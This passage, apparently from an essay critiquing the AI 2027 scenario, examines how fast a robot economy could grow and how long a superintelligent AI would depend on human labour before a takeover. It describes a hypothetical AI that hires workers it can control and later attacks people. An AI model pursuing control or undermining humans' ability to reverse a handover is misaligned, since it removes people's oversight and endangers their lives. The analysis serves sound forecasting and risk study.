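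Agent-5 also depends on human labour, so it spends 2028 hiring displaced workers to build its factories. These workers have little power over it, because they are paid very well and a strike would work only if many of them suspected the same thing at once. An AI that wanted control but didn't want people dead could keep employing them for as long as it liked. Dependence on human labour therefore delays extinction much more than it delays a handover.

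### A robot economy that doubles every year

In AI 2027, the special economic zones are making a million robots a month in 2028. If that rate doubles every year afterwards, they will make about 32 million more robots before Consensus-1 attacks in mid-2030. The world has more than 3 billion workers, so if each new robot did the work of three people, the robots would replace about 3 per cent of them. That might be enough for the AI to manage without people, because machines don't need schools, restaurants or hospitals, but it would leave little spare labour for any work the AI had overlooked.

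Yearly doubling is also too slow for the rest of the story, in which robots have filled large parts of the ocean by early 2030. If the human economy doubles every twenty years and the robot economy starts at 1 per cent of its size, the robot economy would need about seven years to catch up if it doubled every year. Catching up in eighteen months would require doubling about every twelve weeks. The authors expect faster growth than yearly doubling, partly because the robots keep improving, and they point out that some plant and insect populations double in weeks.

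There are good reasons to doubt even the yearly rate. By the authors' account, the fastest-growing countries have sometimes doubled their economies in a little under ten years. Converting car factories to make robots, as countries converted factories in the Second World War, gives a large one-time boost, but further growth requires building new factories. Fast reproduction is possible in insects, but that doesn't show that anyone could by 2029 design a factory that reproduces quickly.

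The comparison with a car factory's yearly output also leaves out most of what the factory depends on. Mines, steelworks, power stations and chip plants would have to double too. If a robot factory could produce equipment worth as much as itself in eight months, but its supply chain cost four times as much as the factory, copying both would take forty months. A superintelligence could design better factories, but it would still have to wait for concrete to set and for tests of the first machines to reveal design flaws.

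The authors admit that all this is hard to predict, and that growth has sped up enormously before. But how fast the robot economy grows matters a great deal for whether people could reverse a handover. If it doubled every three years instead of every year, it would need more than twenty years to catch up with the human economy. For much of that time the AI could not survive without people, who would have several elections in which to decide whether to keep it in charge.
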